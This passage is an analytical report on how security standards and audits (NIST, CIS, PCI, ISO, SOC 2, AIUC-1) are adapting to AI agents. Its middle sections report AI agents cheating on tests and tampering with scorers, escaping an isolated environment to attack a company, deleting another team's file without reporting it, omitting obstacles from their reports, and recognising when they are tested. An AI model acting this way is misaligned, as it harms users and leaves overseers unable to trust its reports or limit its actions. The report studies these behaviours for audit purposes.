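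Financial regulators have been more cautious. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) states that none has adopted the framework as a rule. The consultancy argues that banks and insurers should use it anyway, because it helps them meet several regulators' expectations with one programme. It sells advice on this, but insurance regulation offers some support for the argument. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, has a model bulletin under which insurers are expected to govern their AI and test it for unfair discrimination. The bulletin allows an insurer to base its programme on the framework and mentions version 1.0 by number. A state that adopted this wording would have to decide for itself how to handle a revision of the framework.

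### Whether the framework needs a certificate

Without a certificate, a customer can't easily tell a supplier that has worked through the framework from one that has only read it. Both can claim to be "aligned with NIST", and a careless supplier saves the cost of the work. Suppliers also choose which subcategories to use, and no assessor asks why they skipped the difficult ones. ISO 42001 is better in this respect, because a certified company must at least justify the controls it excludes.

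But a certifier would have little to measure the chatbot against, since NIST, like ISO, sets no limit on wrong answers. Customers might still read the certificate as proof that the chatbot was safe, as they once misread SAS 70 reports. Certifiers competing for clients would also have the same reason to be lenient that the companies scanning online shops had.

A certificate also describes how an AI system was managed at the time of the audit, and the risks may change soon afterwards. NIST (2026) announced in June that it had extended the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems show that some mathematical systems contain true statements that can't be proved within them. NIST presented its proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Annual audits could check that a company does this, but they cannot replace continuous monitoring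 and updating.

NIST was probably right not to create a certificate for version 1.0, because the text leaves so much open. The lack of an independent check is a more serious weakness, and customers can partly make up for it. The shop could write Measure 2.3 into the controls for a SOC 2 report, with its own error limit and a monthly test. The auditor would then report a missed test as an exception, and a customer who read the report could decide whether 2% was good enough.

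## How the existing security catalogues are adding AI

A company that connects an AI agent to its order system still has to pass its usual security audits against the older catalogues. The organizations that publish these catalogues have issued advice on AI more quickly than they did on the cloud, but as of early December 2026 none of them had put AI into a binding requirement.

### The CIS guides and a list of approved tools

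The Center for Internet Security (CIS) published three companion guides on 20 April 2026. They cover language models, AI agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. CIS's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) explains that without such a standard, developers need a separate connection for each combination of model and tool.

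When CIS introduced the first guide, the *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026), it acknowledged that it had written the Controls "before generative AI became an enterprise platform". CIS could have added AI in version 8.1, the latest revision of the Controls, which came out 19 months after ChatGPT, but it kept to its usual practice of publishing companion guides.

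The guides reinterpret existing safeguards such as the allowlist. CIS already advised companies to list the software they approve and block everything else. For agents, CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* also calls for a list of approved tools. Suppose the shop replaces its returns chatbot with an agent that can pay refunds. The software list would let the approved agent run but would not limit what it did next. The tool list might let it look up an order, search the returns policy and request a refund, but not export the customer database.

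That still doesn't stop a customer from talking the agent into a refund that isn't due. CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* says that a request from a model is never an authorisation, so ordinary software has to check it before anything happens. In the shop, the software might confirm that the order exists, that the goods have come back and that the refund is no more than the customer paid. If a hidden instruction caused the model to request a $500 refund for a $40 shirt, the software would reject it. CIS also calls for a person to approve high-impact actions, so the shop might have an employee confirm any refund above $200.

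A company's list of tools can go out of date even if the company changes nothing. Whoever runs an MCP server can change its tools after a customer has approved the server, and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio such changes reach the agent automatically, according to TechInformed's *CIS extends security controls to AI agents and MCP access*. CIS recommends that companies record what each server offers, watch for changes and block new capabilities by default. An auditor who compares the list with the servers once a year would miss a tool that was added and removed between audits.

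Access reviews have a similar weakness. NHI Mgmt Group's *CIS Companion Guides bring AI agents and MCP into CIS Controls* argues that a quarterly review shows which permissions an agent holds, but not the tasks it delegated or the credentials it created during a session. The group sells training on managing software credentials, but the point is sound. The access reviews in PCI DSS, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 all assume that permissions change slowly enough to check every few months.

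The security companies Astrix and Cequence co-authored the guides. Sander (2026), an Astrix employee, writes in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* that Astrix was the principal author of the guides on language models and agents. The company specialises in securing the credentials that software uses, a topic the guides cover at length. Three days after publication, Dasher (2026), in *CIS MCP Security Guide*, presented Cequence's own gateway product as the way to implement the MCP guide.

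The advice may still be sound, since NIST and the PCI Council, which don't sell security products, also advise companies to give AI systems their own credentials. The commercial interest is more likely to affect what the guides leave out. Keeping the shop's agent away from the payment system altogether would be cheaper and safer than any gateway, but a company that sells agent security has little reason to suggest it.

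### NIST's unfinished overlays

The US government drew its 2011 cloud requirements from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue, changes or adds to them for one kind of system, and can fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, SP 800-53 lets each organisation decide how often to review its accounts, and an overlay for AI agents could require a review every week.

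NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the project in August 2025. The concept paper proposed overlays for five use cases:

- using a generative AI assistant, such as one built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

NIST planned to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay to prepare for a workshop, and asked for comments by 13 February. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) also lists a discussion draft on the methodology. But the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), listed no finished overlay or full public draft when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026, after the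 fiscal year had ended. The update was about the project's name, which NIST changed from COSAiS to COSIS because of the executive order on "Super Intelligence".

Companies have used predictive AI, such as fraud detectors and sales forecasts, for years. It may be the easiest case to start with, but it is also where they least need new advice. The shop would need the overlay on single agents, for which NIST has published only the description in its concept paper.

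Even a finished overlay would be optional. It could become binding if a federal agency wrote it into a contract, or if FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, required it. SP 800-53 became binding on cloud providers in this way.

NIST has made more progress with its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, published on 16 December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST suggests considerations for each outcome in the framework and ranks their priority from 1 to 3. For example, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, a company's inventory should include its models, agents, keys and their permissions, and the company should decide in advance when to switch off an AI system's autonomy. Like the original framework, the draft doesn't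 specify how to achieve these outcomes. KPMG thinks regulators might nevertheless use the profile as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care.

NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026 classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen, so it is even further from a list of controls. The overlay project's page still lists the 2025 edition as a source, so NIST will have to account for the newer material on agents before it finishes the overlays.

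Incident response is at an even earlier stage. On 2 November 2026 NIST published its report on the May workshop, covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. If a model update causes the shop's agent to pay a thousand wrong refunds, the shop has an incident to manage even though nobody attacked it. NIST has yet to update SP 800-61, its incident guidelines, and the report leaves the roles of the model's developer, the company using it and the users for future work.

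### PCI's principles and their single "must"

The PCI Security Standards Council published its *AI Principles* on 11 September 2025. The document describes its content as "guidance only" but starts with an obligation for AI systems to comply with any PCI requirements that apply to them. Merchants already had to ensure this. The former assessor jcmunera points out in *AI in Payment Environments* that PCI DSS itself doesn't mention AI.

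The rest of the document lists what AI systems should, may and should not do. They should not hold cryptographic keys or have access to systems they don't need. They should be easy to switch off, and companies should keep logs that let them hold a named person responsible for what the AI did. When planning for incidents, companies should treat an AI system as a potential "malicious insider".

The principles help with some practical questions, such as what an AI system may do in the six-monthly access review. It may gather and summarise the information, but it should not give management-level approval, because it can't accept responsibility. The shop could therefore have an agent prepare the list of accounts, but a manager would still have to sign it off.

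The Council advises merchants to give an AI system its own credentials that they can track and revoke, but leaves the assessor to decide whether the agent's account counts as a user account or a system account.

PCI SSC's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments Guidelines* (2025) is for assessors who use AI in their own work. The Council published these formal guidelines in March 2025, six months before its principles for the merchants being assessed. PCI SSC's *New Guidance Integrating Artificial Intelligence into PCI Assessments* says AI can review documents and help write reports, but warns of false positives and incorrect assumptions.

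### ISO 27090 and the SOC 2 draft

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO 27090, on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026. It belongs to the same family as ISO 27001 and covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. They include prompt injection, which ISO 42001 doesn't mention, as well as poisoning a model's training data and stealing the model.

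ISO 27090 is guidance, and ISO has not added its contents to Annex A of ISO 27001. A company can therefore keep its ISO 27001 certificate without reading ISO 27090, although its risk assessment should cover any serious threat to its AI systems. ISO27001security also criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by outsiders and largely ignoring bugs, design flaws and insiders, so the standard would not cover the thousand wrong refunds.

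The AICPA is the only one of these bodies with a date for new text on AI in the catalogue itself. In October 2026 it proposed a revision of the SOC 2 criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the new points of focus cover subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the revision, it will apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027, but companies may adopt it earlier. An audit that started then and covered all of 2028 would reach customers in early 2029.

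Unless the AICPA also makes points of focus compulsory, an auditor won't be able to object merely because a company ignored prompt manipulation. But the points will remind auditors to ask about it, which has some value because many of them are new to AI.

Auditors can take AI into account before the revision. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* says AI can already affect the risk assessment, management's description of the system and the skills the audit team needs. A customer would expect the description to disclose a supplier's use of AI. In November the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria for writing these descriptions, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

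### Four years of AI against sixteen of cloud

The table counts calendar months from launch, as before, with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the starting point for AI.

| Catalogue | First advice on AI | Lag for AI | Lag for the cloud | Binding text naming AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | September 2025 | 34 months | 58 months | None |
| ISO 27001 | October 2026 | 47 months | 112 months | None |
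| CIS Controls | April 2026 | 41 months | No firm date | None |
| SOC 2 | Draft only, October 2026 | 47 months | No firm date | None |
| SP 800-53 | Outline only, January 2026 | 38 months | Not counted | None |

The entry for PCI DSS leaves out the guidelines for assessors and an earlier blog post, PCI SSC's *AI and Payments Exploring Pitfalls and Potential Security Risks*, either of which would shorten the lag. Each document in the table is the first one devoted to AI. The PCI Council took 78 months to publish its first document devoted to the cloud, so its improvement is even larger by that measure.

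CIS was even quicker with MCP, publishing its guide 17 months after the protocol came out. It had taken about two years to publish a benchmark for Docker and 41 months to cover language models. It was much slower with the cloud, if its first cloud guide was the one for version 7 of the Controls. That version came out in 2018, more than 11 years after EC2.

The starting date makes a big difference, however. EC2 was a service for developers, and few people outside the industry noticed it. The closest equivalent in AI may be OpenAI's programming interface for GPT-3, which let developers rent a language model from June 2020. Counting from then, ISO took 76 months, still well under its 112 for the cloud, but the PCI Council took 63, slightly longer than its 58 for the cloud. The Council's improvement therefore depends on counting from ChatGPT's release.

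ISO doesn't seem to have become faster at writing standards. Work on ISO 27090 began in 2022, and BSI's *Draft ISO/IEC 27090 Cybersecurity* (2025) shows that a draft was ready for public comment in April 2025. The project took about four years, much like the second edition of ISO 27017. ISO saved time by starting in the year ChatGPT appeared, whereas more than four-fifths of the delay in the PCI container guidance came before anyone began work.

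Binding requirements are harder to judge because AI has not been around long enough. PCI DSS and ISO 27001 took 15.6 and 16.2 years to name the cloud in their requirements, and ChatGPT is four years old. If the next edition of ISO 27001 names AI in the early 2030s, it will have taken roughly half as long as it did for the cloud. FedRAMP moved faster, imposing cloud requirements 64 months after EC2 launched. Matching that pace for AI would mean imposing requirements by March 2028, and NIST has not yet issued a full draft of any overlay.

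### Whether faster adoption cancels the gain

Advice that comes out sooner may still reach companies later in their use of a technology, if they adopt it quickly enough. A rough calculation shows how much quicker adoption would have to be. Suppose that the share of companies using a technology rises steadily from zero until the first official advice appears. The average company's time using it without that advice is then

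½ × share using it when the advice appears × lag in years

ISO's advice on the cloud lagged the technology by 9.3 years. Eurostat found that 19% of EU businesses used the cloud in 2014, the year before the advice came out, which is close enough for this estimate. Averaged across all companies, that works out to about 0.9 years of using the cloud without ISO's advice. ISO's advice on AI arrived 2.4 times as fast, but that gain disappears if more than about 45% of companies were using AI by October 2026.

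They may well have been. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that TechInformed cites, 43% of organisations said that more than half of their employees regularly used AI agents, so the share with at least some use must be higher. But the respondents probably work at companies that adopt technology early, while Eurostat counted ordinary businesses. Faster adoption has probably cancelled most or all of the gain for companies like those in the survey, though part of it may remain for a typical European business.

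The same survey suggests that companies' own rules also lag. Only 31% had formally adopted a policy on agents, while 54% reported between one and 100 unapproved agents.

Some of the risk comes from organisations not following existing rules. NHI Mgmt Group quotes a 2026 survey in which 70% of organisations gave AI systems more access than they would give a person doing the same job. Among organisations whose AI systems had too much access, 76% had an incident, compared with 17% of those that kept access to the minimum. Organisations that limit access are probably more careful in other ways, so access may not explain the whole difference. PCI DSS already requires merchants to limit access to what a job needs, and the Council's principles apply that rule to AI unchanged.

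## Where AI differs from cloud and containers as a thing to audit

Access rules carry over easily to AI because an agent's permissions work much like an employee's. It is harder to audit what the agent does with those permissions. If a shop lets its refund agent look up orders and request refunds, an assessor can confirm that from the settings, but no setting shows whether the agent will invent a reason to refuse a refund.

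Standards bodies did catch up with the cloud in the end, helped by four conditions that they could mostly take for granted:

1. Good practice already existed, so a committee only had to write it down.
2. A correctly configured system mostly behaved correctly.
3. The system was still recognisable when the auditor came back a year later.
4. It behaved the same way during a test as at any other time.

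These were only roughly true of the cloud, and some of them are partly true of AI.

### Good practice to write down

ISO's committee had more than a decade of cloud experience when it wrote control 5.23. Some good practice for AI is just as settled, such as giving an agent its own credentials and as little access as possible. But nobody has an equally settled method for making an agent do its job honestly. A common failure is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the checks on a task without achieving the task's purpose. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might instead rewrite the test the program keeps failing.

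In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. If one of the five had not cheated, standards writers could have studied what its developer did differently. Results have since improved, and the best model in a December test cheated in less than 1% of runs. But standards writers can't put that developer's methods in a catalogue of requirements until other people know what they are and have shown that they work elsewhere.

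Methods for detecting cheating are also new. Researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, but *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the test tasks so that software can record when an agent takes one. This reliably counts how often agents take the planted shortcuts, though they may find others.

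Developers write some tests only after something has gone wrong. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests may be sound, since they use different scenarios, but a committee couldn't tell from them which model a careful company should prefer.

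### Two Google models

Companies can avoid many of the usual cloud and container failures by getting settings right, such as whether a storage folder is public or a container runs in privileged mode. That is why the CIS benchmarks can consist largely of settings. But two AI agents with the same settings can behave very differently if they run on different models.

The clearest evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios, weighted equally.

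Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The agent presumably had permission to delete files, so an access review would have found nothing wrong.

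Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios probably offer more temptation to cheat than most office work does, so these rates don't predict how often either model cheats in daily use. The margins of error are also wide. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap of almost 55 points between the two Gemini models is far too large to be chance.

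Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of models' training data. This also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private tests to AI developers, including some that it ranks.

Google announced its ISO 42001 certification in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified, but also states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Google Cloud also claims compliance with ISO 27001, ISO 27017, SOC 2 and PCI DSS for Gemini for Google Cloud, a group of AI assistants.

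A customer can't use any of these to choose between Neon and Flash. In Google Cloud's May 2026 list of services in scope, entries such as "Gemini Code Assist" and "Generative AI on Vertex AI" name a product but not the version of the model behind it. If Google replaced one model with the other, the entry could stay the same. Even an entry that named the version would not help, because the certificate covers how Google manages AI, and an auditor could find the paperwork in order for both models. The certificate would be the same whether Google had decided that Flash's behaviour was acceptable or had never tested for this kind of cheating.

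Outside assessors can judge a company's management correctly without learning much about its models. Coalfire, an assessment firm, reviewed Google against ISO 42001 and NIST's framework, and Google Cloud quotes its verdict of "mature" in the headline of a blog post. The post discusses Google's AI principles and its long experience with responsible development. Even if both are excellent, a customer would still need a test to find out that one model cheats almost eight times as often as another.

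Configuration still matters. The simplest setting is an instruction not to cheat, which Kouremetis (2026) tested on 22 models for the security company Dreadnode in *Every Model Cheats*. Each model attempted 23 security tasks under three conditions: without the instruction, with it, and with a sterner version that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but in four models an instruction increased it. The 1,518 runs work out at one for each combination of model, task and condition, so an increase in a single model could be chance. But a company that copied the instruction from a catalogue wouldn't know whether it had worked on the model it uses.

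Safeguards outside the model are more dependable. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of biological misuse in which an early version of an OpenAI model rarely refused requests when OpenAI had switched off the model's separate filters. Every version with the full safeguards refused the same requests. An auditor can check that such filters are on, much as they would check a firewall. The old assumption about configuration therefore holds fairly well for the software around a model but poorly for the model itself.

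### Ten models between two visits

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, for its major models, and shorter updates for others. Six of these documents show how much can change in a year:

- 11 December 2025: OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, for GPT-5.2
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)
- 7 October 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)
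- 26 October 2026: OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra
- 30 October 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model
- 17 November 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol

Suppose a certifier had given OpenAI a three-year certificate at the start of January 2025 and returned every January. The five documents from 2026 cover seven models, which all fall between the January 2026 and January 2027 visits. Judging by their version numbers, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol also fall between those visits, for a total of ten. With GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from 2025, at least 13 models would have come under the certificate with more than a year left before it expired.

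The releases also come in bursts. An auditor who visited on 1 September 2026 would have missed all five of that autumn's documents, which came out within the next 11 weeks. The next audit would not have been due until the following September. Google's pace was similar. Gray Swan's reports on three Gemini 4 models are dated 10, 12 and 18 November.

Frequent releases matter because a new model may behave better or worse than the last one, so an auditor can't treat last year's results as a minimum for this year's model. On OpenAI's own test, the rate of going beyond the authorised target fell from 48% to zero between two models. But the later GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the system card highlights repeated in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*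 (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI also found the new models easier to talk into breaking their rules, and adjusted them in response.

Customers have good reasons to switch models quickly. The shop might choose the Sol line, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the latest version as its model for everyday work. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, mentions four versions of Sol, from 5.6 to 6.2, and notes that the price halved with version 6. A shop that moved to the cheaper model would have halved its bill, but the tests in its audit file would be of a model it no longer used.

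Cloud services also changed a great deal, but a customer's settings usually kept their meaning. A rule that blocked outside connections to a database was still supposed to block them a year later, whatever the provider had changed underneath. There is no such promise for instructions to an AI model, because the next model may respond differently to the same words.

### Behaviour under test

An access system applies the same rule to an auditor and an intruder, so an auditor who tries to open a forbidden file learns something about every later attempt with the same account. A test of an AI model may reveal less about its later behavior if the model can detect the test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's November 2026 system card reports more signs than before that a model detected it was being tested.

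Such signs don't prove that the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, but they weaken the usual reason for trusting a sample. The shop's test of 500 questions relied on the chatbot treating test questions like real ones. If the chatbot gets 2% of answers wrong when it recognises a test and 6% wrong with real customers, a test of 5,000 questions would still show about 2%, with a smaller margin of error, and the shop would be more confident in the wrong number. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time for this reason.

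Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. NIST warns that evaluators need to look for loopholes in their own tests, because developers increasingly train models by rewarding successful results, which can teach the models to exploit loopholes. The models that Kouremetis studied passed an average of 41.5% of the security tasks without the instruction, but solved only 26.1% honestly. A buyer who saw only the pass rate would have overestimated the models' honest success rate by more than half. A model that passes a test by finding published answers online won't find any for a new problem.

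Companies may also test an agent alone and then put it to work in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and the rate was 94% among those that saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, at a rate of 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen no earlier work.

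Rejecting the cheat helped, but 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Auditors generally treat a control that catches errors as working. But if the shop's refund agent shares a log with the stock and delivery agents, a reviewer could reject every bad entry and the log could still spread the behaviour. The experiments used tasks with automatic checks, so the rates may be lower in work that is harder to game. The results are still a good reason to test agents in the groups they will work in.

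A simpler problem is that the same test can give different results on different days. The attack success rate is the share of hostile prompts that get a model to break its rules. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) note that this figure is specific to one session and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They suggest averaging several runs, which deals with random variation but not with a model that recognises the test.

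### Auditing the change process

Auditors have arguably solved this problem before, with cloud software. Large cloud providers change their software every day, so auditors examine how a company makes changes rather than inspecting each one. They look at who reviews changes, what tests the changes must pass and how staff can undo them, then check a sample of changes to see whether staff followed the procedure. SOC 2 has criteria on managing changes, and METR's auditor looked at how METR's staff approve them.

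EY CertifyPoint (2026) likewise certifies the quality management system behind Google Cloud's software development and deployment under ISO 9001, a general quality management standard. The current certificate runs to June 2027, with surveillance audits in between, and Google doesn't need a new one whenever it changes a product.

Much of this carries over to AI. If the shop changed its model three times in a year, an auditor could ask who approved each change, whether the shop repeated its tests first, and whether it could have gone back to the old model. The auditor could also check who may edit the agent's instructions or add to its list of tools. None of these checks depends on how the model works. Security and access controls carry over almost completely, because the software that enforces them stays the same when the model changes. For example, the rule that a refund can't exceed what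 the customer paid applies to any model the shop connects.

A good change process can also catch bad behaviour. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. On 6 November it received updated versions, and the model then refused every request on the test it had previously failed. SecureBio submitted its final report four days before the public release on 17 November. An auditor could check those dates and see that OpenAI acted on the finding before release.

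AI differs from cloud and containers when someone has to decide whether a test result is good enough. A test of an ordinary software change often has a right answer. After an update to the shop's login system, for example, a former employee's account either opens the customer database or it doesn't. A test of a model produces a rate, and there is no agreed pass mark. Google presumably has a procedure for releasing models. Neon and Flash could both have gone through every step, and the auditor would then report that staff had followed the procedure in both cases. EY CertifyPoint acknowledged this limit in an earlier version of its ISO 9001 certificate, which disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organisation.

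Cloud providers also set some of their own targets. One might promise that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, while another might promise 99.99%. Auditors could do useful work without agreement on the right figure, and customers can compare the two promises because people broadly agree on what downtime is. Model developers have no such common measure of honesty. Each can pick its own test, and OpenAI and AISI showed that two reasonable tests can rank the same models in opposite orders.

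A standards body could try to settle the matter by adopting one test and setting a limit, say a 5% cheating rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. Neon and Flash would fail, and GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, would pass. Claude Opus 5.5 would pass with 4.1%, although its true rate could be as high as 7.8%. More runs would reduce that uncertainty, but they wouldn't show that cheating was the right thing to measure. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan benchmark, which tests resistance to prompt injection. That resistance may matter more to the shop, because its agent reads messages from strangers all day. A company whose agents only tidy its own files might well care more about cheating.

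## Forms of AI assurance that can be updated faster

Nobody has settled how often an AI agent may cheat or invent an answer, but some organisations have gone ahead anyway. Private bodies have written AI catalogues that they can revise more often than ISO revises its standards, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work in their offices. The catalogues mostly suit companies that use AI, such as the shop with its refund agent. The evaluators study how a developer trains, tests and uses its models, including some unreleased ones.

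### One risk in four catalogues

In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents in businesses. Trout and colleagues report that AIUC revises the standard every quarter and that certified companies must pass standardised tests every quarter. The same year, the Cloud Security Alliance published its AI Controls Matrix, a counterpart to its older catalogue for cloud services, and a certification that uses the Matrix, STAR for AI. The Matrix focuses on cybersecurity.

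The treatment of hallucinations shows how far these catalogues differ from ISO's and NIST's:

| Scheme | Hallucinations | Testing | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Has its own controls, with specific safeguards | Company must pass outside tests | Quarterly |
| STAR for AI | Covered by a general control on checking outputs | Required, no pass mark | Unknown |
| NIST AI RMF | Named as a risk, with suggested safeguards | Recommended, no pass mark | Every few years |
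| ISO 42001 | Not mentioned | Required, no pass mark | Probably every five years |

Under AIUC-1, the shop would need a filter that checks each of the chatbot's answers against the written returns policy, and the chatbot would have to show customers the source of each answer. An outside tester would then try to make the chatbot invent a policy. Under STAR for AI, the shop would have to check the chatbot's outputs for errors in general, and could set its own limit on invented policies.

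Trout and colleagues' comparison makes AIUC-1 look good, and some of them have an interest in the subject. Several work for AIUC, and others work for insurers, which would save money if they could rely on a certificate for part of their checking. One works for Anthropic and another for OpenAI. But they also describe AIUC-1 as rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target".

### What a quarterly test can catch

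According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff first help a company seeking certification fix whatever is missing. AIUC then runs technical tests on the system in production, covering risks such as hallucinations, prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. An independent audit comes last. Testing the whole system is an advantage for the shop because its agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools as well as on the model.

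The arrangement also gives AIUC a lot of influence over the result. It owns the standard, coaches the candidate and runs the tests, so the auditor relies on evidence from a company that gains when more customers pass. The *AIUC-1* page on arc42's software quality site cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative of a single small company. Larger firms have since joined in. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* combines adversarial testing with a structured audit, but BSI also has a commercial interest because it sells the service.

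Private ownership is fairly common in this field. Payment brands founded the PCI Council, and accountants wrote the SOC 2 criteria, which only accountants may use. Leniency is the worse danger, as when the scanning services passed online shops that had serious flaws. Trout and colleagues mention a proposal that might limit it. Governments would license private bodies to write standards and test AI products against them. Makers of products that passed would get some legal protection, and a government could revoke the licence of a body whose tests were too easy.

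An assurance scheme that tests quarterly instead of annually shortens the wait for a new model's first test. If a shop changes models on a random day, the next quarterly test is six or seven weeks away on average, while the next annual audit is six months away. But quarterly tests can still miss a model entirely. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. A shop that always used the latest Sol and had tests on 1 September and 1 December would have used GPT-6 Sol with customers without the scheme ever testing it. To prevent this, the scheme would need to require a retest whenever the model changes.

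Frequent revision makes certificates harder to compare. If a certificate lasts a year and the standard changes every quarter, customers could see valid certificates against four or five editions at once. One supplier might have been tested against a new kind of prompt injection that another supplier's tests didn't include. ISO 27001 had a milder version of this problem during its last transition period. AIUC-1's quarterly tests should reduce the difference, provided every supplier takes the current ones. Customers should therefore ask for the latest test results and check that they cover the model and tools the supplier uses now.

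Specialist catalogues came first for the cloud as well. The Cloud Security Alliance published its first cloud catalogue 44 months after Amazon launched EC2, and its AI catalogue at most 37 months after ChatGPT, so it has become a little faster. But ISO didn't write its own cloud control until twelve and a half years after that first catalogue. A good specialist catalogue evidently doesn't make the older bodies act faster, and companies can ignore it. FedRAMP had more force because federal agencies required it.

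### Insurers as a source of standards

Insurers could play a similar part for AI, since they can refuse cover or charge more for it. They also pay claims when a standard is too weak, which gives them a reason to want a strict one. Trout and colleagues base their case on Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with fire hazards from electrical equipment. It wrote standards, tested products against them, and certified those that passed. No law required its mark, but insurers and shops came to expect it, and building codes later referred to its standards.

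A private standard could become a binding rule quickly. In 1995 Underwriters Laboratories investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. It published a standard for the device in late 1996, and the American electrical code required the device from 1999.

Residential fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of roughly 27%. American houses changed in many other ways over those years, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the device. Trout and colleagues also concede that the comparison with electricity is imperfect, mainly because AI changes faster. A toaster that passes a test will behave the same way a year later, while an AI system may not.

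Insurers currently seem to know little about the AI risks they carry. Most of their exposure to AI agents comes from general policies that don't mention it and whose premiums don't account for it. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people, but underwriters who are this easily satisfied won't put much pressure on their customers to manage AI risk better.

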